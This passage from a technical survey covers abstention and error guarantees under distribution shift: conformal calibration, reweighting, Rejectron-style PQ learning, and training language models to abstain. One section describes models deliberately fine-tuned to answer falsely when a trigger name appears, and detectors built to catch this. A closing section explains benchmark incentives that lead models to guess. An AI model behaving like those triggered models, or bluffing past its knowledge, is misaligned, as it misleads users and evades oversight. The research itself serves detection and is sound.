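Wang and colleagues tested COIN on two sets of general-knowledge questions, splitting each at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. With a target of 15%, the average error rate of Qwen2.5-14B was 14.2% on one set and 12.6% on the other. When only a tenth of the questions were used for calibration, the rates fell to 13.1% and about 10%, because a smaller sample gives a higher bound and so a stricter cut-off. On the first set, the model kept 85% of its correct answers, 36 percentage points more than with an earlier method.

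In Wang and colleagues' test with another model, the version of COIN that uses Hoeffding's inequality seemed to keep more correct answers than the Clopper–Pearson version (92% compared with 79%), although its bound is looser. This is probably because they scored a trial as zero whenever the test error rate exceeded the target. The looser bound gives a more cautious cut-off, which keeps fewer answers but results in fewer zeros.

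### Where the guarantee fails

The binomial calculation assumes that new problems come from the same source as the calibration set, so that an accepted answer to a new problem is as likely to be wrong as one the developer marked. Hard problems break this assumption. At the same cut-off, the detector in the earlier cost example had a selective risk of 1.2% on easy problems and 25% on hard ones. With enough easy problems, that cut-off would pass calibration for a 2% target, and this result would be correct for easy problems. Marking another 10,000 easy answers would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not help the developer estimate the risk on hard problems.

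Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. The developer sets a threshold on an equal mix of easy and hard questions to keep the average error rate below 10%, but the error rate on the hard questions alone may still be well above 10%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which applies similar methods to stopping a model's reasoning early, acknowledges that "distribution shift tends to break all guarantees".

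A shifted score can even make abstaining harmful. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems wrong. If the shifted score rejects 10% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, 18 wrong and 40 right answers remain, and the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 20% to 31%.

If only the mix of problems changes, separate thresholds can help. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the proportions of different groups of questions. They then set a threshold for each group, defined by features such as subject and difficulty, and divided the allowed failure probability among the groups. On ARC, the grade-school science questions, two of their three models had no violations in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions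 than with a single threshold. Difficulty was the grouping that mattered, since violations returned to 11% without it. (The correction covers the number of groups but not the 100 cut-offs tried within each, so the formal guarantee is weaker than it looks.)

Each group needs at least 30 labelled problems. When a group has fewer, the method uses the threshold of a broader group. This is dangerous for hard problems without labels, because the broader group would consist mostly of easy problems. Abstaining on the whole group of hard problems would be safer.

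### Reweighting the easy problems

Under overlap, easy problems can stand in for hard ones. The developer weights each calibration problem by its density ratio, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate. The error rate among accepted answers then becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the sums run over accepted answers and $L_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

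In the earlier example, the easy set is 90% algebra and 10% geometry, and the hard set is 10% algebra and 90% geometry. The weights are therefore 1/9 for algebra and 9 for geometry. If the model accepts every problem and gets 1% of the algebra and 20% of the geometry wrong, its error rate on the easy set is 2.9%. The weighted error rate is 18.1%, which matches the error rate on the hard set, and the developer can calculate it without marking any hard answers.

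The price is a smaller effective sample. A common measure of it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and falls when a few dominate. Of 300 accepted answers in the example, about 30 are geometry, and these carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample is only 37. As a rough guide, if all 300 answers are right, the bound is nearer 8% than 1%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also works with the sum of squared weights in its treatment of covariate shift.

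More extreme weights cause a worse problem. Suppose one type of problem makes up 10% of the hard set but 0.1% of the easy set, so its weight is 100. A calibration set of 300 easy problems has a 74% chance of containing none of this type. The weighted error rate then leaves out a tenth of the hard problems, with little sign that anything is missing. If the set contains one, that single answer strongly affects the result.

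Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) estimates a capped ratio directly and proves that the ratio is easier to learn when the cap is lower. But with a cap of 20, the rare type would count for about 2% of the hard set instead of 10%. If the model gets every problem of that type wrong, the estimated error rate will be about eight percentage points too low.

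Even when overlap holds, the guarantees are weaker than for ordinary calibration. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee for weighted conformal risk control holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular set may give a threshold whose risk exceeds the target. The guarantee also requires the true density ratio, and the case of an estimated ratio is open. The finite-sample guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise does not cover the additional error from estimating the ratio.

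*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) has a useful safeguard. Its test for each new problem includes that problem's own weight and allows for the possibility that the answer is wrong. The formula implies that with a 10% limit, a problem that carries more than 10% of the total weight gets no answer, however good its score. As the density ratio grows without bound, the method always abstains. This is the right behaviour, but it depends on knowing that the ratio is large.

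For an out-of-support input, $p(x)$ is zero and no weight exists. In the addition example, where the easy set contains only short sums and the hard set only five-digit ones, every calibration problem has a true weight of zero, so the weighted error rate is 0/0.

Software may hide this failure. A classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly might give every short sum a density ratio of around 0.001 instead of exactly zero. The formula divides by the total weight, so equal weights cancel and the result is the ordinary error rate on easy problems. The developer would see a low, plausible error rate for hard problems, even though the model may get every one of them wrong. A simple check is to average the weights over all the easy problems, before any abstention. With the true ratios, the expected average is the share of the hard distribution that lies inside the easy support, so it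 should be close to 1 if overlap holds. An average far below 1 means either that overlap fails or that the sample has missed some rare problems with large weights.

### What a few labelled hard problems would buy

A random sample of hard problems with reliable answers avoids all these difficulties. The developer can apply the cut-off chosen on the easy set, mark the accepted answers, and compute the ordinary bound. No correction for multiple cut-offs is necessary if this is the only one tested. The 95% bounds are:

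| Accepted hard answers marked | Bound with no errors | Bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A small sample can reveal a bad cut-off much more easily than it can confirm a good one. If the true error rate is 25%, ten marked answers have a 94% chance of including at least one error, but ten answers with no errors would only show that the rate is probably below 26%. The table counts only accepted answers, so a system that abstains on half of the hard problems needs about twice as many labelled problems.

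Gu and colleagues' rule needs fewer labels than a Clopper–Pearson bound, but it controls the error rate only on average. With 25 labelled hard problems and a 10% target, it permits one wrong answer, because (1 + 1)/(25 + 1) is 7.7%. The same sample could not certify 10% with a Clopper–Pearson bound, because the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3% even when all 25 answers are correct.

Getting the sample is the harder part. If experts can label only the hard problems that they can solve, the labelled ones are probably easier than the rest, and the bound applies only to problems of that kind. Some labels may also be wrong. If experts are wrong 40% of the time, most of their disagreements with a good model could be the experts' mistakes.

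### Detectors fitted on truthful easy cases

Without labels for hard cases, a developer has to hope that a detector fitted on easy cases still works on hard ones. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned each of their models to judge statements truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob. In each of the 12 datasets, they treated the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

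To build their detector, they trained a probe at each layer on Alice's easy examples, so every example produced a list of probe outputs. They fitted a normal distribution to these lists and scored new examples by their Mahalanobis distance from it. The fitting data included no false answers or hard problems, but the detector still distinguished Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. It was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the models behaved clearly differently for the two names.

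Every example used for fitting contained "Alice", so a detector could have scored well just by picking up a different name in the activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this clue by using 16 names for truthful answers and 16 for faulty ones. They fitted the detectors on easy examples with four of the names for truthful answers. The hard test examples used the other twelve, along with twelve of the names for faulty answers, so no name in the test had appeared in the fitting data.

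Detection became much less reliable. The best detectors fitted only on truthful easy cases had an average AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving detectors access to unlabelled hard cases as well raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. The averages over all the detectors they tried varied greatly by task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
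| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of these failures have other explanations. Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there may have been nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, where detection was also close to chance. The science data were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. The clearest evidence that the old names had helped comes from testing one detector on Mistral with both the old and new names. The new names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except modular addition.

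### Why a high AUROC does not give a cut-off

An AUROC of 0.94 shows that the detector ranks hard false answers above hard truthful ones well, but it doesn't give the developer a threshold. A developer with only easy data has to set the threshold using easy truthful answers. If hard problems raise the scores of truthful and false answers alike, the detector can still rank them well, but that threshold will flag too many truthful answers to hard problems.

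Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for truthful easy cases, 3 for truthful hard cases and 5.2 for false hard cases. The AUROC on the hard cases is 0.94. A cut-off of 1.64 flags 5% of the truthful easy cases, which looks reasonable, but it also flags 91% of the truthful hard ones. A cut-off of 4.1 would flag 14% of the truthful hard cases and 86% of the false ones, but the developer couldn't find it without knowing which hard answers are truthful. With unlabelled hard cases, the developer could see that the scores had moved, but not which scores belong to truthful answers.

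Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation, and they report AUROC to avoid choosing one. Much other work on abstention also leaves the problem open. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) compares scores on shifted data but leaves to future work how to build the calibration set and pick the threshold. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions about text in images, and selects abstention thresholds on a validation split of each dataset. That is sound practice when labels exist, but it does not show how well a threshold would work on a dataset without them.

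### Abstention learned on TimeQA

A model trained to abstain has no explicit cut-off to move, but its tendency to abstain can still change from one set of problems to another. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Silence Is Golden* using TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each paired with a passage. The easy half uses explicit dates, such as "in 2009", and the hard half uses less direct ones, such as "after October 1969". For some questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is "No Answer".

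They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, first on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point and an exactly correct answer earned 2, with separate points for format. This scoring favours guessing. Ignoring partial credit, the model should answer unless it estimates that "No Answer" is more than twice as likely to be right as its best guess. After training on the easy half, it abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable easy test questions and on 228 that had answers.

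The ability to answer carried over to the hard half fairly well. When Zhou and colleagues compared training sets, the model trained on easy questions matched the correct response on 29.8% of the hard ones, while the model trained on hard questions matched it on 26.7%. However, 26.7% is the same as their result for a simpler reward, and with the main reward the model reached 35.8% on the hard half. These percentages count a correct "No Answer" as a match, so they don't show how well abstention transferred. When they measured abstention separately, reinforcement learning improved it on the easy half, but on the hard half it made the model answer many more of the unanswerable questions instead of abstaining.

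They also tested the models on other datasets. One was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them unanswerable. Of the 3,000 questions they used, 1,531 had no answer. The table shows how often each model abstained, calculated from their counts:

| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 83% | 71% |
| 1.5B, supervised training on easy TimeQA | 69% | 45% |
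| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on easy TimeQA | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 7B, before training | 13% | 1.3% |
| 7B, supervised training on easy TimeQA | 69% | 22% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize to other domains. The SQuAD figures are a little more encouraging for supervised training, which widened the gap between the two columns for both models. But the overall rate of abstention changed unpredictably. Supervised training made the small model abstain less and the larger one far more, while reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention.

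SQuAD is also fairly similar to TimeQA, since in both the model must judge whether a passage contains the answer. The researchers created unanswerable cases from two sets of multiple-choice questions by removing the correct option. After supervised training on easy TimeQA, the 7B model abstained on only 33 of 240 such cases in the first set and 42 of about 240 in the second. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model abstained on five in the first set and eight in the second.

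## Algorithms that guarantee few errors by rejecting some inputs

A threshold set on easy problems guarantees nothing about hard problems outside the easy distribution's support. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to guarantee few errors on any hard distribution, whether or not it overlaps with the easy one. Their guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to a limited class of rules that the developer knows. They call this setting PQ learning.

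The learner receives $n$ problems from P with their correct answers and $n$ problems from Q without answers. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs. It uses $h$ to answer inputs in $S$ and rejects all others, meaning that it abstains on them. Two rates measure how well it does:

$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S].$$

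Let $C$ be the known class of rules, each of which answers yes or no. The learner succeeds if, for every true rule $f$ in $C$ and every pair of distributions P and Q,

$$\Pr[\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q \leq \epsilon] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the two samples of problems. The full definition also requires that the number of problems and the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

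The error rate here is the share of all hard problems, including rejected ones, that the learner answers wrongly, so it can be much lower than the selective risk. If $\text{err}_Q$ is 1% and the learner answers a tenth of the hard problems, up to one in ten of those answers may be wrong. The definition limits rejections only on easy problems, because no learner can be guaranteed to answer a fixed share of the hard ones.

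### An interval on a line

Suppose each input is a number, and the true label is positive inside some interval and negative outside it. The training points 4, 5 and 6 are positive, and 1, 2, 9 and 10 are negative. The left end of the interval must therefore lie between 2 and 4, and the right end between 6 and 9.

| Test point | Intervals that fit the training data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | some contain it, some don't | reject |
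| 4.5 | all contain it | yes |
| 7 | some contain it, some don't | reject |
| 8 | some contain it, some don't | reject |
| 12 | none contains it | no |

The answer for 12 is certain, because an interval that contained both 6 and 12 would also contain 9 and 10. A distance score would nevertheless flag 12 first, since it is outside the range of the training data and farther from its nearest training point than the other four points are from theirs. The certainty depends entirely on the assumption that the true rule is a single interval. If the rule could consist of two separate intervals, the second might cover 12 and 4.5 might fall between them, so the learner would have to reject all five points.

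El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule, described earlier, rejects every unsettled point and never makes an error. However, Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that the rule can reject every test point even when P and Q are the same. This happens with intervals if all the training points are negative, since a tiny interval could surround any new point.

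Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by allowing a few errors. An interval that contains no training point must fit in a single gap between neighbouring training points. The learner can therefore count the test points in each gap, reject those in any gap with more than $k$, and answer "no" on the rest, making at most $k$ errors. If 50 of 1,000 test points are in one gap and no other gap has more than five, then with $k = 5$ the learner rejects only those 50 points and gets at most 0.5% of the test set wrong.

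Each of the 50 points looks normal alone, so only their crowding is suspicious. To notice the crowding, the learner needs a sample of the hard problems, but not their answers. Without such a sample, no method can learn even intervals for arbitrary P and Q.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' main algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules:

1. Train $h$ on the easy problems. Because the class contains the true rule, some rule in it answers them all correctly.
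2. Search the class for a rival $g$ that agrees with $h$ on every training problem and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test problems as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test problems, reject every input on which $g$ and $h$ differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ for all inputs that remain.

In the interval example, $h$ might be the interval from 4 to 6. The interval from 3 to 8 also fits the training data but gives different answers on 3, 7 and 8, which are 60% of the test points. If $\epsilon$ is below 60%, Rejectron rejects the inputs where the two intervals differ. Every interval that fits the training data agrees with $h$ on the remaining test points, 4.5 and 12, so Rejectron then stops. The resulting rule also applies to new inputs. It would answer no for 8.5, which could be wrong because the training data do not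 settle that point. But if Q often produced such numbers, a large test sample would probably have included some.

The search in step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure. The developer creates an artificial dataset with $n + 1$ copies of each training problem, labelled with $h$'s answer, and one copy of each remaining test problem, labelled with the opposite answer. Disagreeing with $h$ on one training problem then adds more errors on this dataset than disagreeing on the whole test set could remove. Detectron later adapted this search to neural networks.

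Few errors remain when Rejectron stops. The true rule $f$ is a possible rival because it is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training problems. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test problems, the search would find $f$ or a rival that disagrees even more, and Rejectron would continue. This holds even if an adversary who has seen $h$ picks the test problems.

Rejections on easy problems are also rare. Every rival agrees with $h$ on all the training problems, so Rejectron rejects none of them, and new easy problems come from the same source. A very complicated accepted region could include all the training problems by chance and still exclude many new easy ones. But each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test problems, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, which limits the region's complexity.

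The exact bound depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the first and third of three points but not the second. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, Rejectron achieves $\text{rej}_P \leq \epsilon^*$ and $\text{err}_Q \leq 2\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

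For intervals, with 10,000 problems from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With a million problems they are 1.5% and 3.1%. A developer who cares more about errors can choose a smaller $\epsilon$, but the bound on rejections rises in proportion to $1/\epsilon$.

Up to logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{v/n}$, whereas the error in ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, shrinks like $v/n$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes and distributions for which every learner's expected $\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{v/n}$, even with an unlimited supply of unlabelled hard problems.

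### Rejecting without labels

A second version, URejectron, uses no answers. It searches for two rules that agree on the easy inputs but differ on many of the hard ones, and rejects the inputs where they differ. Its guarantee is almost the same as Rejectron's. A developer can combine it with any classifier that makes no errors on the training data, including one with more than two possible answers.

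However, URejectron may reject problems unnecessarily. In the interval example, neither the interval from 11 to 13 nor an interval around 4.5 contains any training points. Without labels, either could be the true rule. With a low enough $\epsilon$, URejectron would reject all five test points, including the two whose classification the training labels determine. Its search is also computationally harder because it covers pairs of rules.

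Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple one-round version on handwriting. They trained one classifier to recognize eight lowercase letters from 56,000 images and another to tell training images from test images, then rejected the images that the second classifier labeled as test images. In one test set, half of the images were capitals. In the other, half were made by copying eight images that the letter classifier had got wrong 3,000 times each and slightly changing one pixel in each copy.

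At suitable thresholds, this method rejected few ordinary lowercase letters and made few errors on the test images it accepted. For comparison, SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% on the set with capitals but 76.78% on the set with near-copies. Each near-copy looks like an ordinary letter, so the problem can't be detected from a single image, just as with the 50 points in one gap. However, the researchers needed the test labels to find suitable thresholds. A developer without answers to the hard problems could measure only the rejection rates.

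### How many hard problems remain

The price of Rejectron's guarantee is that it may reject most or all of the hard problems. The general limit is

$$\text{rej}_Q \leq \text{rej}_P + \text{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, describes a test with partial overlap, in which a classifier trains on images of the digits 0 to 5 and must then say whether digits from 0 to 9 are even or odd. If the digits in each set are equally common, the distance is 0.4, so a learner that rejects 1% of the training digits rejects at most 41% of the test digits. When there is no overlap at all, the distance is 1, and the limit permits rejecting everything.

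Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound that can be much tighter when P and Q overlap. If every problem is at most $\Lambda$ times as likely under Q as under P, the learner rejects at most $\Lambda \times \text{rej}_P$ of the hard problems. In the earlier example, where the easy set was 90% algebra and the hard set 90% geometry, the distance was 0.8 and $\Lambda$ was 9. If the learner rejects 1% of the easy set, the first bound allows it to reject up to 81% of the hard set, and the second allows up to 9%.

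Both bounds describe the worst case. In the interval example, if Q produced only numbers above 10, it would have no overlap with the training points, but the learner could still classify every number correctly. Rejectron has to reject all longer sums when the class contains both addition rules. The outcome depends on whether the rules that fit the easy data disagree on the hard problems, and overlap is one way to ensure that they mostly agree.

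### A fixed cost for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade use Chow's costs, with 1 for an error and $d$ for an abstention. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain to minimize the worst total cost under any rule in a given class that fits the training data. It can compute this worst case because it knows the class, $d$, the training data and the test inputs.

In the example with 50 test points in one gap, suppose $d$ is 0.2. Answering no everywhere could give a loss of 50, because the true interval might cover all the points in that gap. Abstaining on all 50 gives a loss of 10, and the true interval might cover five points in another gap, for a worst case of 15. Abstaining on 45 of the 50 and answering the other five is slightly better, with a worst case of 14.

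If $h$ has no training errors, the expected cost per test problem is at most

$$d \cdot \text{TV}(P, Q) + \frac{2v \log_2 3n}{n}.$$

For intervals and 10,000 problems, the second term is 0.6%, while Rejectron's bounds are 13% and 26%. The lower bound of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ doesn't apply, because Kalai and Kanade minimize the total loss on the hard problems and don't separately limit rejections of easy ones. Their guarantee also holds only on average over samples. A version that held with high probability would need an extra term of order $d/\sqrt{n}$.

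The bound can be tightened when the distributions differ but overlap. For any $k \geq 1$, the developer can replace the distance with the total amount by which Q exceeds $k$ times P, and multiply the second term by $k$. For the algebra and geometry sets, with $d = 0.2$ and a second term of 0.6%, the original bound is 16.6%. With $k = 9$, the first term is zero and the bound falls to 5.4%.

Without overlap, the bound is $d$ plus the second term, while never answering gives a loss of exactly $d$. The bound therefore doesn't ensure that using the model on hard problems is beneficial, but it does ensure that the expected loss will be small. By contrast, the detector in the earlier hospital example had a loss of 224 on the hard set, compared with 200 for never answering. With a second term of 0.6%, Kalai and Kanade's bound would be 206, provided that the true rule was in the class.

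### Accepting or rejecting the whole set

Rejectron assumes that the developer can find the best rule in a class for any dataset. Even for linear classifiers, which answer yes when a weighted sum of features exceeds a cut-off, this can take an impractical amount of computing. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner reject the hard set as a whole. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

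- Soundness: if it accepts, its error rate on Q is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if P and Q are identical, it accepts.

The learner would then have to accept all five test points in the interval example or reject all five. With a low error limit, it would have to reject 4.5 and 12 along with the unsettled points.

One of their algorithms compares the moments of the hard set with those of P. Moments are averages of products of up to $k$ features. For $k = 2$, they include the average of each feature, of its square, and of the product of each pair. If any moment differs noticeably, the algorithm rejects the hard set. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the answers to the easy problems and uses the polynomial's sign to answer the hard ones.

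This works for a class if every rule in it lies between two polynomials of low degree whose average squared gap under P is small. The squared gap is a polynomial, so if enough moments of P and Q match, its average is also small under Q. A polynomial that predicts the easy answers well then also predicts the hard ones well. The method makes no assumptions about Q, but the number of moments grows quickly with the degree. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

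Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, combinations of linear classifiers, and decision trees. These algorithms require training inputs from a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random strings of yes-or-no features. For some other classes of classifiers, Klivans and colleagues proved that certifying the answers on a hard set takes far more computation than ordinary learning.

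Matching moments is also so strict that the learner may reject a set whose total variation distance from the easy distribution is much smaller than the error the learner is allowed to make. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) replaced moment matching with a one-sided check and removed outliers. The check allows the average square of any low-degree polynomial to be somewhat larger on the hard set than under P, but not many times larger. If a polynomial's average square is too large, the algorithm finds a cut-off above which almost all the points must be outliers, removes those points and checks again.

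Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the easy set, and a tenth of the hard problems have the value 10. The average square is then 10.9 on the hard set, compared with 1 on the easy set. Fewer than one in a million easy problems have values above 5 or below −5, so the algorithm can remove every hard problem in that range while removing almost no easy ones.

When the true rule fits both sets perfectly, the learner accepts any hard set within a chosen distance $\theta$ of the easy distribution, with an error rate of at most $2\theta + \epsilon$. For $\theta = 2\%$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the limit is 5%. The same procedure can reject single problems, and it produced the first PQ learners whose computing time does not become unmanageable as the number of features grows. These learners still require simple training distributions.

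*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to more complicated rules, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", by separately filtering the inputs that $h$ labels yes and those it labels no. For such rules of size $s$, the running time is a power of the number of features, and the method reduced the exponent from about $\sqrt{s}$ to about $(\log s)^2$.

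The need for a simple training distribution reflects a computational difficulty, not just a gap in the proofs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without assumptions about P, rejecting whole sets is computationally about as hard as rejecting single problems. Their proof turns a learner that rejects whole sets into one that rejects single problems. Each rejection gives a little information about which problems come from Q. The proof uses this information to keep splitting the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the problems come from one distribution.

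Rejecting single problems was already known to be hard even for linear classifiers, so rejecting whole sets must be hard too. A learner can avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers if it can get the answers to easy problems of its choice before it receives the hard ones. A developer whose staff can solve any easy problem could provide those answers.

### Whether the assumptions can hold for language models

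The assumption that the true rule stays the same is often reasonable. For example, the correct answer to a sum does not depend on whether the sum appeared in training. The assumption may fail for questions about current law, since a new statute changes the answers. The theory also mostly covers yes-or-no answers, while language models write free text. A developer could still apply it by treating a problem and a proposed solution as one input and asking whether the solution is correct.

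The known class is the greater difficulty. The table shows how many problems from each distribution Goldwasser and colleagues' bound requires for at most 10% rejections on P and 20% errors on Q, with 95% confidence:

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | about 18,000 |
| Linear classifiers with 10 features | 11 | about 110,000 |
| Linear classifiers with 4,096 features | 4,097 | about 61 million |
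| Networks with 7 billion 16-bit weights | at most 112 billion | at most about 3.3 quadrillion |

The last row uses the fact that a class of $N$ rules has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$. These are worst-case numbers, and a particular task may need far fewer problems. But a class this large probably also contains networks that fit all the easy problems and disagree with $h$ on almost any hard one. Rejectron would then reject nearly the whole hard set.

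Real training procedures aren't guaranteed to find these rivals. If the search misses one, Rejectron may stop too early and leave more errors than the bound allows. Kalai and Kanade note that such methods have proven useful with neural networks, but without theoretical guarantees. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms with guarantees for some simple networks that predict numbers. These algorithms accept or reject the whole test set. The networks they cover are much simpler than a language model trained on ordinary text.

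A smaller class would solve these problems but might not contain the true rule. Suppose the true rule is ordinary addition, but the developer's class contains only the rule that keeps the last four digits of each number. That rule fits every short sum, so the labelled data would not reveal the mistake. Rejectron has no other rule in the class to compare it with, so it accepts all the five-digit sums and gets every one wrong.

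Theorists measure this mismatch by $\lambda$, the lowest sum of the error rates on P and Q that any single rule in the class achieves. It is zero if the class contains the true rule, and 1 in the example with the wrong addition rule. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that nobody can generally estimate $\lambda$ without labels from Q. He proved that the error rate of a classifier on hard problems is at most $\lambda$ plus

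$$\sup_{g \in C}\Bigl(\Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq g(x)] - \text{err}_P(g)\Bigr),$$

where $\text{err}_P(g)$ is the error rate of $g$ on easy problems. This second quantity is large if some rule does well on the easy problems but often disagrees with $h$ on the hard ones. It involves no hard answers, so a developer can estimate it. In the example it is zero, and the whole error is in $\lambda$, which the developer cannot see.

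Even a slight mismatch can weaken the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both the easy and the hard problems, no learner can guarantee to keep both the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta = 2\%$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' error bound divides the mismatch on easy problems by the permitted rejection rate. If the best rule errs on 1% of the easy problems and the learner may reject 10% of them, the bound on errors is above 20%.

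Language models produce an answer in many steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, imitates an expert and stops when any of a small set of alternative policies, each consistent with all the expert's demonstrations, would choose a different action. If the same network chooses every action and the maximum total penalty for mistakes stays fixed, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the number of steps.

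SeqRejectron needs recordings of the situations an expert encountered in the new environment, but not of the actions the expert took. For a self-driving car, these could be dashcam videos from another city, without a record of the steering. For a language model, the situation at each step is the text so far, so a recording of the expert would be a written solution to the hard problem. A developer who had such solutions could check the model's answers against them instead.

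## Training language models to say they cannot solve a problem

The algorithms with guarantees need a small, known class of rules, which nobody has for a language model. A developer can instead train the model to abstain, but most of its other training makes it more likely to guess.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang trace guessing to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and text that mentions a birthday usually states a date. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that the model has never seen about 20% of the birthdays in new text. If it imitates the text faithfully, it will state a date for those too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthday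 questions wrong. The proofs for the 2026 *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this bound is nearly tight, because a learner that memorizes every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest is wrong about that often.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess.

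OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On an accuracy leaderboard, o4-mini scores two points higher despite making nearly three times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each error would give scores of −51 and −4 per 100 questions. A model that never answered would score zero, so at a 50% confidence threshold even the newer model guesses too much. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so these figures illustrate the incentive to guess but don't measure its effect.

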